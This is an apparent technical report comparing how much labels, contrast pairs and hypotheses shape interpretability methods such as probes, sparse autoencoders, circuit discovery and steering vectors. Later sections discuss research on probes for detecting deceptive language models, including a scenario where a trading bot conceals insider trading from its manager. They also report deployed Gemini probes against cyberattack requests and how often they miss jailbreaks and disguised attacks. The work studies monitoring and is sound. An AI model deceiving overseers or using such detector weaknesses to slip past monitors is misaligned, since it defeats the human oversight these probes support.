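# Supervised and Unsupervised Interpretability Methods: What Labels and Contrast Pairs Contribute

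## What supervision means in interpretability

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks compute internally and why they behave as they do. Its methods read or change the numbers inside a network, and they differ in how much a human must supply. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as positive sentiment, from these numbers, and a researcher trains it on examples labeled with the right answer. A researcher needs only a large body of text to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which breaks the same numbers up into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. Other methods use pairs of contrasting inputs or a hypothesis about how the network solves a task.

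Machine learning is called supervised if the examples come with answers, called labels, and unsupervised if they do not. Interpretability researchers adopted these terms, but labels are only one way to specify what a method should look for, and researchers disagree about which other ways count as supervision.

### Activations, directions and patching

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token position. In the model that *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) examines, each activation has 2,304 numbers. When that model processes the sentence "The film was a delight", its activation at "delight" after any one layer is therefore a point in a 2,304-dimensional space.

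Many methods assume that the network stores a concept, meaning a property that a human can name, as a direction in this space. Suppose activations had only three coordinates and the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) represented positive sentiment. A researcher could then measure sentiment by projecting an activation onto that direction. The activation (2, 1, 5) scores 0.6·2 + 0.8·1 = 2, while (−1, −0.5, 5) scores −1. Adding three times the direction to the second activation raises its score to 2, and if the assumption holds, the model should then treat the review as positive.

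Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call this the linear representation hypothesis and judge it a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Probes and interventions along single directions work for many concepts, but some representations are nonlinear or spread over several interacting subspaces. They also warn that a direction which steers a model towards refusing requests may not be the only way the model represents refusal. Below, "feature" therefore means a direction or unit proposed as representing something, whether or not the network uses it.

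*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) defines superposition as a network representing more features than it has dimensions, which forces some feature directions to overlap. For example, a network might represent three features as directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is active, with strength 1, projecting onto either of the other directions gives −0.5 instead of 0. This interference does little harm as long as few features are active at once.

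Projection shows what an observer can read from an activation. To find out what the network does with it, researchers use activation patching. They run the network on one input, replace chosen activations with those from a run on another input (the counterfactual input), and look at how the output changes. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, illustrates this with addition. The original input is "17+25=", where 7 and 5 make 12, so there is a one to carry. The counterfactual input is "30+47=", where there is nothing to carry. If some part of the activation holds the carried one and nothing else, replacing that part with its value from the run on "30+47=" should change the answer from 42 to 32.

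The choice of counterfactual input matters a good deal here. Had the researcher picked "38+47=", both sums would carry, the swap should leave 42 in place, and the experiment could not tell the parts that hold the carry from parts that do nothing. (Some authors also speak of patching when they overwrite activations with zeros, averages or noise. Below, the term means replacement from another input unless the text says otherwise.)

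### Where human information enters

A person can add information to an interpretability method at five points: when choosing the inputs, labelling them, pairing them, stating a causal hypothesis or an output metric, and selecting and naming the results.

Researchers choose the inputs for every method. An SAE trained only on activations from English news reports has had no data from which to learn a latent (a unit of its dictionary) for the indentation of computer code. Researchers also choose where in the network to read activations. For most of their tasks, Mueller and colleagues tried every layer but only "a few manually selected token locations". These choices are easy to overlook because they are made before the method is applied.

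Labels are the most familiar kind of supervision. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* takes 5,000 examples with a concept and 5,000 without it, averages the activations of each group, and subtracts the negative average from the positive one to get the difference in means. The labels determine which average each activation goes into, so the result depends directly on them. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) studies how a concept's direction changes from layer to layer, using about 250 pairs of sentences for each of 17 concepts. Language models wrote the sentences, and a pair was kept only if several models agreed on its label, so no one had to annotate the data by hand. For one concept, exfiltration, about 72% of the pairs nonetheless had their positive and negative labels swapped, and Henry had to extract the direction again. If the swapped pairs were otherwise like the rest, the difference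 in means was 0.28 − 0.72 = −0.44 times its correct value, so it pointed the opposite way and was less than half as long. An SAE trained on the same sentences could not have had this problem, because its training doesn't use the labels.

Unlike a label alone, a contrast pair matches an input with a partner that differs from it in one concept and, ideally, in nothing else. Researchers commonly use such pairs to build steering vectors, which they add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The choice of partner determines which contrast the vector captures. Human raters who checked a sample of Henry's pairs found that the negative sentences for "moral valence" were morally bad when they should have been morally neutral. Henry accordingly reads the resulting direction as the axis between good and bad rather than the presence of moral content.

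Once the sentences are chosen, the difference in means does not depend on how they are paired. As Henry notes, the mean of the differences within pairs equals the difference between the two class means, so shuffling the pairs gives the same vector. Pairing matters earlier, when the sentences are chosen, because it makes the two classes alike apart from the property being studied.

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) uses contrast pairs in the fitting itself. As *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) describes it, the researcher appends a positive answer to one copy of a prompt and a negative answer to another, and CCS looks for a direction that gives the two activations opposite scores, both far from the undecided midpoint. Nobody labels which answer is true, but the method relies on whoever built the pairs knowing that the answers are mutually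 exclusive.

A causal hypothesis is harder to supply. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a subspace (a set of directions) where swapping values between inputs has the effect the hypothesis predicts. In the addition example, the hypothesis is a small program that has a variable for the carried one and computes the answer each swap should produce. Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC) requires less supervision. It looks for a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that carries out a task, by removing connections whose patching barely changes the output. It needs only a metric for the change in output, not a hypothesis about the intermediate steps. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), the usual metric is the KL divergence, which compares entire probability distributions over outputs, and the alternatives are task-specific metrics,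 such as the difference in score between two particular answers.

Mueller and colleagues write that "like the counterfactual input, the metric defines the task". Their example is a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary". If the counterfactual input replaces one of the two names with a random one, the task becomes preferring the right name to a random name, which is different from producing the right name. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) adds that a discovered circuit also depends on the threshold for removal, the search procedure and the size of the components into which the researcher has divided the network.

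The results of unsupervised methods still have to be interpreted after fitting. CCS returns an axis, but somebody must determine whether a high score means "true" or "false". SAE training returns a dictionary of unnamed latents. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that researchers now often use language models to name them. The model reads the texts that activate a latent most strongly and writes an explanation. In one refinement, another model predicts the activations from that explanation to check its quality.

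Choosing among latents can add as much information as labelling would. To find which SAE latents correspond to a variable such as the carried 1 in addition, Mueller and colleagues trained a mask, a yes-or-no decision for each latent, using the hypothesized causal model as supervision. The selection therefore depended entirely on the hypothesis, even though the latents were learned without it.

The table sets seven methods against the five points.

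| Method | Inputs | Labels | Pairing | Causal hypothesis or metric | Selection and naming afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Examples with and without the concept | Yes | Not needed | None | Layer; the name comes with the label |
| Difference in means | Examples with and without the concept | Yes | Optional, helps only in building the data | None | Layer; the name comes with the label |
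| Steering vector | Prompts that do and do not show the behaviour | Yes: which side is which | Usual | None to compute it | Layer and strength |
| CCS | Prompts with two possible answers | No | Yes: two answers that exclude each other | None | Which sign means "true" |
| DAS | Inputs for one task | Supplied by the causal model | Yes | Causal hypothesis | Layer and token position |
| ACDC | Inputs for one task | Correct answers, if the metric uses them | Yes, unless zeros replace the patched activations | Metric and threshold | What each component in the circuit does |
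| SAE | Large text corpus | No | No | None | Names for latents; choice of latents for a concept |

DAS is listed under labels because its causal model computes the value of each variable for every input, and these values serve as labels even though nobody annotates the inputs by hand. The exception for ACDC is real but narrow. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which introduced the algorithm, reports that the version that replaces activations with zeros fully recovers the circuits of toy models.

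### Disagreement over the word "unsupervised"

One common criterion for supervision is whether the researcher names the property in advance. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) calls the established kinds of probing "fully supervised" on this ground, and describes dictionary learning, which includes SAEs, as training an unsupervised probe. Shi and colleagues divide the methods in nearly the same way. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research plan from Google DeepMind, lists probing and steering as supervised and dictionary learning as unsupervised. It also lists automated interpretation, in which a model writes the explanations, as unsupervised, although this is the step where the properties get their names.

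Henry distinguishes supervised from unsupervised methods differently. The paper first appeared in May 2026, and the August revision compares difference in means with two trained classifiers and calls it "the unsupervised baseline". All three methods received the same training examples, divided into the same positives and negatives. Difference in means subtracts the mean of the negatives from the mean of the positives, so it needs one bit of information per sentence, just as a classifier does. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* applies the same formula and describes the result as a linear classifier. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) cites a 2023 paper by Zou and colleagues as an example of supervised work, and Henry cites the same paper as a source for the difference-in-means direction. Calling the method unsupervised still has some justification,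 because it involves no optimisation against labels and a researcher can often generate contrasting sentences where no annotated data exist.

Mueller and colleagues use a third criterion, calling a method unsupervised if it provides its features "without access to a high-level causal model". DAS is therefore supervised and SAEs are unsupervised. This criterion suits a benchmark whose goal is to find the causal model. Read literally, it would also count a probe trained on ten thousand labels as unsupervised, though Mueller and colleagues do not draw that conclusion. The benchmark's SAE entry combines an unsupervised dictionary with a supervised selection of latents, because the mask that selects them has access to the causal model.

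ACDC automates the search for a circuit, but only after someone has chosen a task, written prompts and counterfactual prompts, and fixed a metric and a threshold. The word "automatic" makes it easy to mistake for an unsupervised method. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* credits the algorithm with rediscovering known circuits "without human intervention", which is true only of the search. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) presents another way of finding circuits, which needs positive and negative examples, and therefore says "we cannot do unsupervised circuit discovery". The same is true of ACDC with paired prompts.

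In the rest of this report, each use of "supervised" specifies where the information enters. Probes, differences in means and most steering vectors are supervised by labels, CCS by pairs, DAS by pairs and a causal hypothesis, and ACDC by pairs and a metric. SAE training is unsupervised, meaning that it uses no labels, pairs, hypotheses or task metrics, but the method is no longer unsupervised once someone picks a latent because it matches a concept. These terms apply whether a person or a language model supplies the information, though the source may greatly affect the quality.

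### A toy example with a known answer

Real networks rarely allow anyone to check a method against the truth, because nobody knows in advance which direction is the right one. A made-up network with two-dimensional activations does allow it. Suppose it processes reviews. Each review has a sentiment s, which is +1 for praise and −1 for complaint, and a topic t, which is +1 for films and −1 for restaurants. The activation is

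activation = s·(1, 0) + t·(0, 3) + noise,

where the noise has mean 0 and variance 1 in each coordinate and is independent of s, of t and between the coordinates. A favourable film review with noise (0.4, −0.7), for instance, has the activation (1.4, 2.3).

Praise and complaint are equally common, and so are films and restaurants, but s and t have a correlation of 0.8. For two variables that take the values +1 and −1 equally often, the correlation is the share of cases in which they agree minus the share in which they disagree. Sentiment and topic therefore agree in 90% of reviews, and a collection of 1,000 looks like this on average:

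| Review | s | t | Number | Mean activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film, praise | +1 | +1 | 450 | (1, 3) |
| Restaurant, complaint | −1 | −1 | 450 | (−1, −3) |
| Film, complaint | −1 | +1 | 50 | (−1, 3) |
| Restaurant, praise | +1 | −1 | 50 | (1, −3) |

Sentiment is the target concept, and its direction is (1, 0) by construction. Topic is a confound, a property that varies with the target in the data and that a method can mistake for it. Changing the topic from restaurants to films moves the activation by 6 units, while changing the sentiment from complaint to praise moves it by only 2. The noise has a standard deviation of 1.

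*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) analyses concept directions with a model that adds together an intended concept, an unwanted concept and noise. It uses this model to distinguish between the direction that makes a concept easiest to read and the direction in which activations move when the concept changes.

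## Probes trained on labelled examples

A researcher who wants a sentiment probe first picks a layer and a token position, runs the network on a set of labelled reviews and saves one activation per review. The network itself stays as it is. Call the activation of review i xᵢ and its label yᵢ, with 1 for praise and 0 for complaint. The usual probe is a logistic regression, which has a vector w with one weight per coordinate and a constant b, and converts an activation into a probability of praise:

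p(x) = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

With w = (2, 1) and b = 0, the favourable film review from the toy example, whose activation is (1.4, 2.3), scores 2·1.4 + 2.3 = 5.1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.994. Training adjusts w and b to make the cross-entropy as small as possible:

L = −Σᵢ [yᵢ log p(xᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − p(xᵢ))]

Confident mistakes add the most to this sum. The film review adds 0.006 if its label is "praise", but 5.1 if someone has labelled it "complaint".

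A probe with thousands of weights and a few thousand training examples can fit patterns that occur in those examples only by chance. Researchers therefore often penalize large weights, and they test the probe on held-out examples. If they need a yes-or-no answer, they also choose a threshold for p, preferably using a third set of examples.

The choice of layer makes a large difference. Henry divided each network into stretches of layers, each around a peak in how well a concept's two classes separate, and compared the concept's direction at the start and end of each stretch. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged only 0.285 over 493 combinations of concept and model. So a direction from one layer may not represent the same concept well several layers later. Probes from just after a stretch outperformed probes from its peak in 69%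 of the combinations, but this seems to be because later layers do better in general, since they outperformed probes from other layers at matched depth only 53% of the time.

### Two directions for one concept

A difference-in-means probe is one of the simplest linear classifiers. Its weight vector w is the difference between the two class means, and its threshold is halfway between them, so it assigns each input to the class with the nearer mean.

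In the toy example, 90% of the favourable reviews are about films and 10% about restaurants, so their mean activation is (1, 0.9·3 − 0.1·3) = (1, 2.4). The complaints have the opposite mean, (−1, −2.4). The difference in means is therefore (2, 4.8), which is about 67° from the sentiment axis and only 23° from the topic axis.

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) corrects the difference in means for how much activations vary within each class. In the toy example, this means dividing each coordinate of the difference by its within-class variance. The first coordinate varies only because of noise, which has variance 1. The second also varies with topic, because some favourable reviews are about restaurants, and its variance is 9·(1 − 0.8²) + 1 = 4.24. The result is (2/1, 4.8/4.24) = (2, 1.13), about 30° from the sentiment axis.

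If the noise follows a normal distribution, one can calculate how well each direction classifies new reviews, with the threshold at zero:

| Direction | Angle to sentiment axis | Accuracy at correlation 0.8 | Accuracy at correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, (2, 4.8) | 67° | 90% | 50% |
| LDA, (2, 1.13) | 30° | 92% | 63% |
| True sentiment direction, (1, 0) | 0° | 84% | 84% |

The true sentiment direction is the least accurate on new reviews from the same collection. Topic is good evidence of sentiment in that collection and is easier to detect, so a classifier built for accuracy ought to use it. The difference in means relies almost entirely on topic and classifies fewer than one in a hundred of the unfavourable film reviews correctly. Testing on held-out reviews can't reveal this reliance because they have the same correlation between topic and sentiment. Detecting it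 requires reviews in which topic and sentiment vary independently, or matched pairs that differ only in sentiment.

Even if nothing else varies with the label, the best direction for detecting a concept may not be the one that represents it. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues made this point about brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013). Suppose one channel records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and a second records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best classifier has the weights (1, −1). The second channel gets as much weight as the first although it contains none of the signal, so a surgeon who used the weights to locate a brain function might cut in the wrong place.

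In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the two classes differ by (3, 0), so only the first channel carries the signal. But the noise in the two channels is correlated, so the optimal weights also use the second channel and are proportional to (1, 2). These weights raise the correlation between score and label from 0.83, for the first channel alone, to 0.92. They propose a way to convert such weights back to the direction in which the signal moves the data. For a single concept, the conversion multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix of the data, which here gives (1, 0) up to scale. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies this conversion to magnetic recordings of brain activity because raw weights are also given to sources that only help cancel noise.

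In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) extended the argument to neural networks that classify images. They show that for yes-or-no labels, the direction that best explains the activations in terms of the label is the difference in means. They tested this with concepts they could add or remove, such as a timestamp pasted onto photographs of skin lesions. By comparing the same image with and without the timestamp, they measured the direction in which the concept moved the activation. In all 13 convolutional layers of one network, and on all three controlled datasets, the difference in means was closer to that direction than the weights of a trained classifier were, although the classifier separated the classes better.

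The ranking is reversed in the toy example, with LDA at 30° and the difference in means at 67°. Applying the conversion to the LDA weights doesn't help, because it gives back the direction of the difference in means, (2, 4.8). The conversion removes weights that cancel noise unrelated to the label, but topic is related to the label. So the difference in means is the better estimate of how a network represents a concept if nothing else varies with the label, but it can be much worse than LDA if something does.

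### Whether the probe does the work

Another objection is that a probe may learn the task by itself, in which case its accuracy is weak evidence about what the network represents. If the activation at each word identifies that word, a probe with enough parameters and labelled text can memorise that "delight" is usually a noun and "eat" a verb, even if the network represents nothing like parts of speech.

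Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring a probe's selectivity, which is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task. For part-of-speech tagging, the control task assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random, and the word kept that tag wherever it occurred. No network could have learned these tags from language, so a probe can only get them right by memorising them.

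On activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Judged only by accuracy on real tags, the two probes look equally good. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy, whereas dropout, then the most popular way of restraining such probes, did not reliably help. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had the higher selectivity, 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may give higher accuracy because word identity is easier to read there.

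*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects to the control task. In English, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The task therefore rewards pure memorisation and doesn't look much like language. This seems a fair criticism of selectivity as a general score, though it matters less if the control targets the particular shortcut a researcher is worried about.

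*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses targeted controls of this kind. Its probes predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising only position. In one control, all activations at a position share a random label. In another, the real labels are shuffled among the activations at each position, which keeps position as informative as before but removes any other link between activations and labels. All 50 probes beat the second control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Position therefore cannot account for these results, though some other confound still could.

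### Information that the network does not use

Even a selective probe shows only that information is present. A network may compute something that no later layer uses. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-level scale and put a successful probe near the bottom. Claims near the top require intervening on the feature and measuring what changes.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, test whether a network uses a property by deleting what a probe finds. They train a linear probe for the property, remove the probe's directions from the activations by projection, train another probe on what is left, and repeat until a new probe does hardly better than always guessing the most common label. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They then run the rest of the network on the altered activations. If the network still predicts words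 as well as before, it was probably not using the property at that point in its computation.

They applied this to the last layer of BERT, a language model that fills in hidden words. A linear probe predicted whether a word begins a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Deleting this information barely changed BERT's word prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. For coarse parts of speech, the probe's accuracy was 92%, and deleting the information cut word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%. Across the six properties they studied, probe accuracy was essentially unrelated to how much deletion reduced word prediction accuracy.

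These numbers are for words that BERT could see in its input. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words, as in most of BERT's training, deleting the beginnings of phrases lowered BERT's accuracy by 0.8 percentage points and deleting the ends lowered it by 1.5. Deleting the same number of random directions lowered it by 0.3 and 0.4 points, respectively. BERT therefore does make some use of phrase boundaries, but far less than one might expect from the probe's accuracy.

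The random deletions serve as a control, because any large change to an activation may do harm. For grammatical relations between words, such as subject and object, INLP removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and word prediction accuracy fell to 7.1%. Deleting 738 random directions reduced it to 12.3%, so most of the drop can't be attributed to the loss of grammatical information. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that random deletion even did more damage than INLP in two of three cases, but not more than two more precise methods, mean projection and LEACE. Mean projection removes the differences between class means, and LEACE is designed to make the smallest change that prevents a linear probe from detecting the property.

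Confounds are also a problem when deleting a direction, even when the deletion is precise. In the toy example, deleting the difference-in-means direction, (2, 4.8), gives praise and complaint the same mean, so a linear probe on the original mix of reviews can do little better than guess. In the one remaining dimension, however, sentiment still moves the activation by 92% as much as before, while the effect of topic has shrunk to 38% of its original size. The two effects now cancel on average. A researcher would conclude that the deletion had removed sentiment, when it had mostly removed topic.

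Elazar and colleagues partially check for this by giving the correct value of the deleted property back to the network, retraining its final part and seeing whether performance recovers. It recovered for coarse parts of speech but reached only 73.8% for grammatical relations, so INLP had removed other information as well.

### Labels for deception

All of this assumes the labels are right. Annotators can label parts of speech by reading the sentence, but to label deception they would have to know what the model believes and intends, which nobody can determine directly.

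Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, had Llama and Qwen models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters write arguments about factual questions, some honest and some deceptively defending plausible but wrong answers. Linear probes could not distinguish the two kinds in the smallest models, but they reached 70–80% accuracy on models with more than 7 billion parameters and more than 90% on versions trained for reasoning. Using iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the study also found between 20 and almost 100 directions per model that predict deception. Finding so many directions could mean that the models represent deception richly, or equally that deceptive arguments differ from honest ones in dozens of ways, most of them unrelated to an intention to deceive.

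Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers do not yet have the examples they need to evaluate such a detector. The dangerous case is strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. Many supposed examples have simpler explanations. For instance, a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice may just be giving a trained response, without trying to make Alice believe anything.

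A reply that looks deceptive may also be role-play. In one prompt from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, which MASK would count as dishonest. But the reply also contained stage directions ("I snap to attention, my posture ramrod straight"), which suggests that the model was writing fiction. Other papers use a scenario in which the model is a trading bot that acts on an insider tip and then has to report to its manager. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) tested their deception probes in this scenario, but Smith and colleagues doubt whether the model believes it is deceiving a real person.

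A prompt may also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to convince it otherwise. A researcher would label Gemini's claim to be Qwen a lie, but Gemini may well believe it. In the MASK scenarios, by contrast, telling the model to stop role-playing almost always made it give its real identity.

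One way around these problems is to take the labels from the model's written reasoning, where it sometimes states explicitly that it intends to mislead. Smith and colleagues consider such labels sound for current models. But every positive example then contains words about deceiving, which correlate with the label as topic does in the toy example. A probe could reach perfect accuracy by detecting these words and still miss a model that deceives without saying so. Labelling statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its motive, makes examples easier to collect, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes.

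Smith and colleagues argue that without trustworthy examples, nobody can check whether a deception probe trained on role-play also detects strategic deception. They do not claim that deception probes fail, and such a probe might work well. But being able to check matters a great deal if a developer is to halt a deployment because a probe fired.

### Probes in deployed systems

Companies have begun to use probes for properties that people can label. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks, and reports that its findings informed the probes now running in Gemini products. Security experts labelled the short training prompts by the type of request they contained, so nobody had to guess at beliefs. A probe also needs little extra computation, because it uses activations that the model already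 computes. The best probes had about the same error rate as a separate language model reading the same prompts, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

The difficulty was getting probes to work on inputs unlike their training data. Kramár and colleagues trained most of them on short prompts, then tested them on prompts of up to a million tokens, on known jailbreaks (prompts rewritten to evade safeguards), and on attacks that a language model had disguised as stories. The table gives the share of attacks each classifier missed and, in the last column, the share of harmless long prompts it flagged.

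| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Jailbreaks missed | Disguised attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring tokens | 9.5% | 0.0% | 7.6% | 38.5% | 82.1% |
| Probe using the best 10-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% | 1.2% |
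| Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions | 8.6% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

The linear probe fails because it averages its score over all tokens. If 200 tokens of an attack score +5 among 900,000 harmless tokens at −1, the average rises only from −1 to −0.9987. Taking the highest-scoring tokens instead catches every long attack, but among a million tokens a harmless one nearly always scores high too. Using the highest-scoring window of ten tokens avoids both problems. Adding long prompts to the training data works about as well, but training takes 22 times as much compute. None of the probes in the table comes close to reliably detecting disguised attacks.

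Kramár and colleagues also combined the two kinds of classifier, so that the probe decides the clear cases and passes the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the probe passed on about 8% of prompts, the combination made fewer errors than either classifier alone. They also report a combination that beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost. The error bars on these comparisons are wide.

Probes can keep working after some changes to their input. *Legible Failures* (2026) trained probes to detect when a model mixes up which obligation in its prompt belongs to whom, and then froze them. On all six models, the probe remained a better guide to errors than the model's confidence when given new names and obligations, new surrounding text, or more interfering material. These changes leave the task the same, and nobody was trying to fool the probe, which probably explains much of the difference from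 the Gemini results.

Deployed probes can also fail because developers keep updating the underlying model. If an update adds 1 to every score, the ranking of prompts and therefore the AUROC stay the same, but the probe now flags harmless prompts that used to score just below the threshold. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) compared several ways to detect this problem after fine-tuning. Measuring the false-alarm rate at the actual threshold, on a trusted set of harmless prompts, caught most of the damaging updates, while checking the ranking missed most of them. A general test for shifted activations also caught most of them, but it flagged about half of the updates that had done no harm.

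## Steering vectors from contrast pairs

A steering vector changes a model's activations, while a probe only reads them. A researcher adds the vector while the model is writing to make the text more cheerful or less evasive, for example, without retraining the model. The vector is usually the same difference in means that can serve as a classifier. If that difference partly reflects topic, a probe built from it will misclassify some reviews, and steering with it will change what the model writes about.

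### One pair, many pairs and principal components

Turner and colleagues (2023) introduced activation addition, which needs only one pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". The researcher runs the model on both, records the activations a at one layer and subtracts:

v = a(x⁺) − a(x⁻)

During generation, the researcher replaces each activation a at that layer by a + λv, where λ is the steering strength. In the original method, prompts longer than one token give one difference per position, and the researcher adds these to the first positions of the new prompt. Using a single pair takes little work but gives an imprecise vector, because v contains everything that distinguishes the two prompts. For example, "Love" and "Hate" also differ in spelling and in how often people use them.

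Contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Panickssery and colleagues published in 2024, averages over N pairs:

v = (1/N) Σᵢ [a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)]

Here xᵢ is a question, yᵢ⁺ the answer that shows the behaviour and yᵢ⁻ the answer that does not. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) gives an example for short-sightedness. The question offers (A) 100 dollars after a week or (B) 10 dollars right now. The two prompts in the pair differ only in their final letter, which is "B" for the short-sighted answer and "A" for the other. Braun reads the activation at that letter after layer 13 of 32 in Llama 2 7B Chat, averages over 250 such pairs, and adds the result at the same layer at every step of generation.

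Other studies read and add at different places. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, average the activations over all tokens of the prompt and steer at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 21 of two other models. They also measure strength relative to the activation itself, because activations are much longer in some layers and models than in others:

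a → a + α‖a‖ · v/‖v‖

With α = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the activation it changes.

Representation engineering, a family of methods that Zou and colleagues described in 2023, often uses the first principal component of the pair differences instead of their mean. If dᵢ is the difference within pair i, this component is the unit vector u that maximises Σᵢ(u·dᵢ)². The vector −u gives the same sum, so the researcher still needs the labels to decide which of the two points towards the behaviour.

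### What matching achieves

In the toy example, where sentiment moves the activation by 2 and topic by 6, the unmatched collection gave the difference (2, 4.8). Suppose the researcher instead pairs every favourable film review with an unfavourable one, and does the same for restaurant reviews. The average difference between film reviews is (1, 3) − (−1, 3) = (2, 0), and restaurant reviews give the same result. The vector is exactly the sentiment direction, although the method was given no description of topic or of where the network represents it.

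Matching is rarely perfect. If 10% of the pairs set praise for a film against a complaint about a restaurant, the mean becomes 0.9·(2, 0) + 0.1·(2, 6) = (2, 0.6). In general, the second coordinate is 6 times the net share of pairs in which topic changes along with sentiment. Mismatches in opposite directions therefore cancel in the mean, but they do not cancel in the principal component:

| Pairs | Mean difference | Its angle to sentiment | Angle of first principal component |
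|---|---|---|---|
| Same topic in every pair | (2, 0) | 0° | 0° |
| 10% also go from restaurant to film | (2, 0.6) | 17° | 40° |
| 10% go from restaurant to film, 10% from film to restaurant | (2, 0) | 0° | 90° |
| Random pairs from the unmatched collection | (2, 4.8) | 67° | 72° |

The principal component depends on squared differences, so a change of 6 counts nine times as much as a change of 2, regardless of sign. In the third row, the principal component is the topic direction, while the difference in means is still exactly right. Squaring also means that pairing the same sentences differently can change the principal component, though it doesn't affect the difference in means.

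The version of representation engineering that Xenos and colleagues use for comparison subtracts the average negative activation from each positive one, so it doesn't compare the two members of each pair. In the toy example, it would return the topic direction even if every pair were perfectly matched, because the favourable reviews differ from one another in topic more than they differ from the unfavourable ones in sentiment. It did better on their real data. On Gemma 2 9B, it scored lower than CAA on all four benchmarks, but mostly by a small margin.

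Steering can tolerate an error of 17° but not one of 67°. The average restaurant complaint is at (−1, −3). Adding the vector with the 17° error, (2, 0.6), moves it to (1, −2.4), which is still clearly about a restaurant. Adding the vector with the 67° error, (2, 4.8), moves it to (1, 1.8), which is on the film side, so the model would start praising a film.

### Pairs that differ in more than the concept

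Multiple-choice pairs have a confound, the answer letter. If "B" were the short-sighted answer in 70% of Braun's pairs and "A" in 30%, the vector would contain 40% of the difference between the two letters. Researchers can remove this difference from the vector by balancing the letters, but the model may still be biased toward certain answer tokens. Tan and colleagues (2024), whose experiments Braun builds on, found that this bias explained part of the variation in steering even when the training data were balanced.

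Topic is harder to balance, because researchers first have to notice it. Xenos and colleagues tested its effect on ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark. They grouped instructions into five topics and built two equal-sized training sets, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single topic. They tested grand-mean centring, a relative of CAA whose vector runs from the average of all class means to the mean of the target class. With the skewed data, the cosine similarity between this vector and the topic direction was 0.849, an angle of only about 32°. The steering score, which combines the presence of the concept with fluency and relevance on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Using topic labels to remove the topic direction raised the score to 0.583, so topic accounted for essentially all of the loss.

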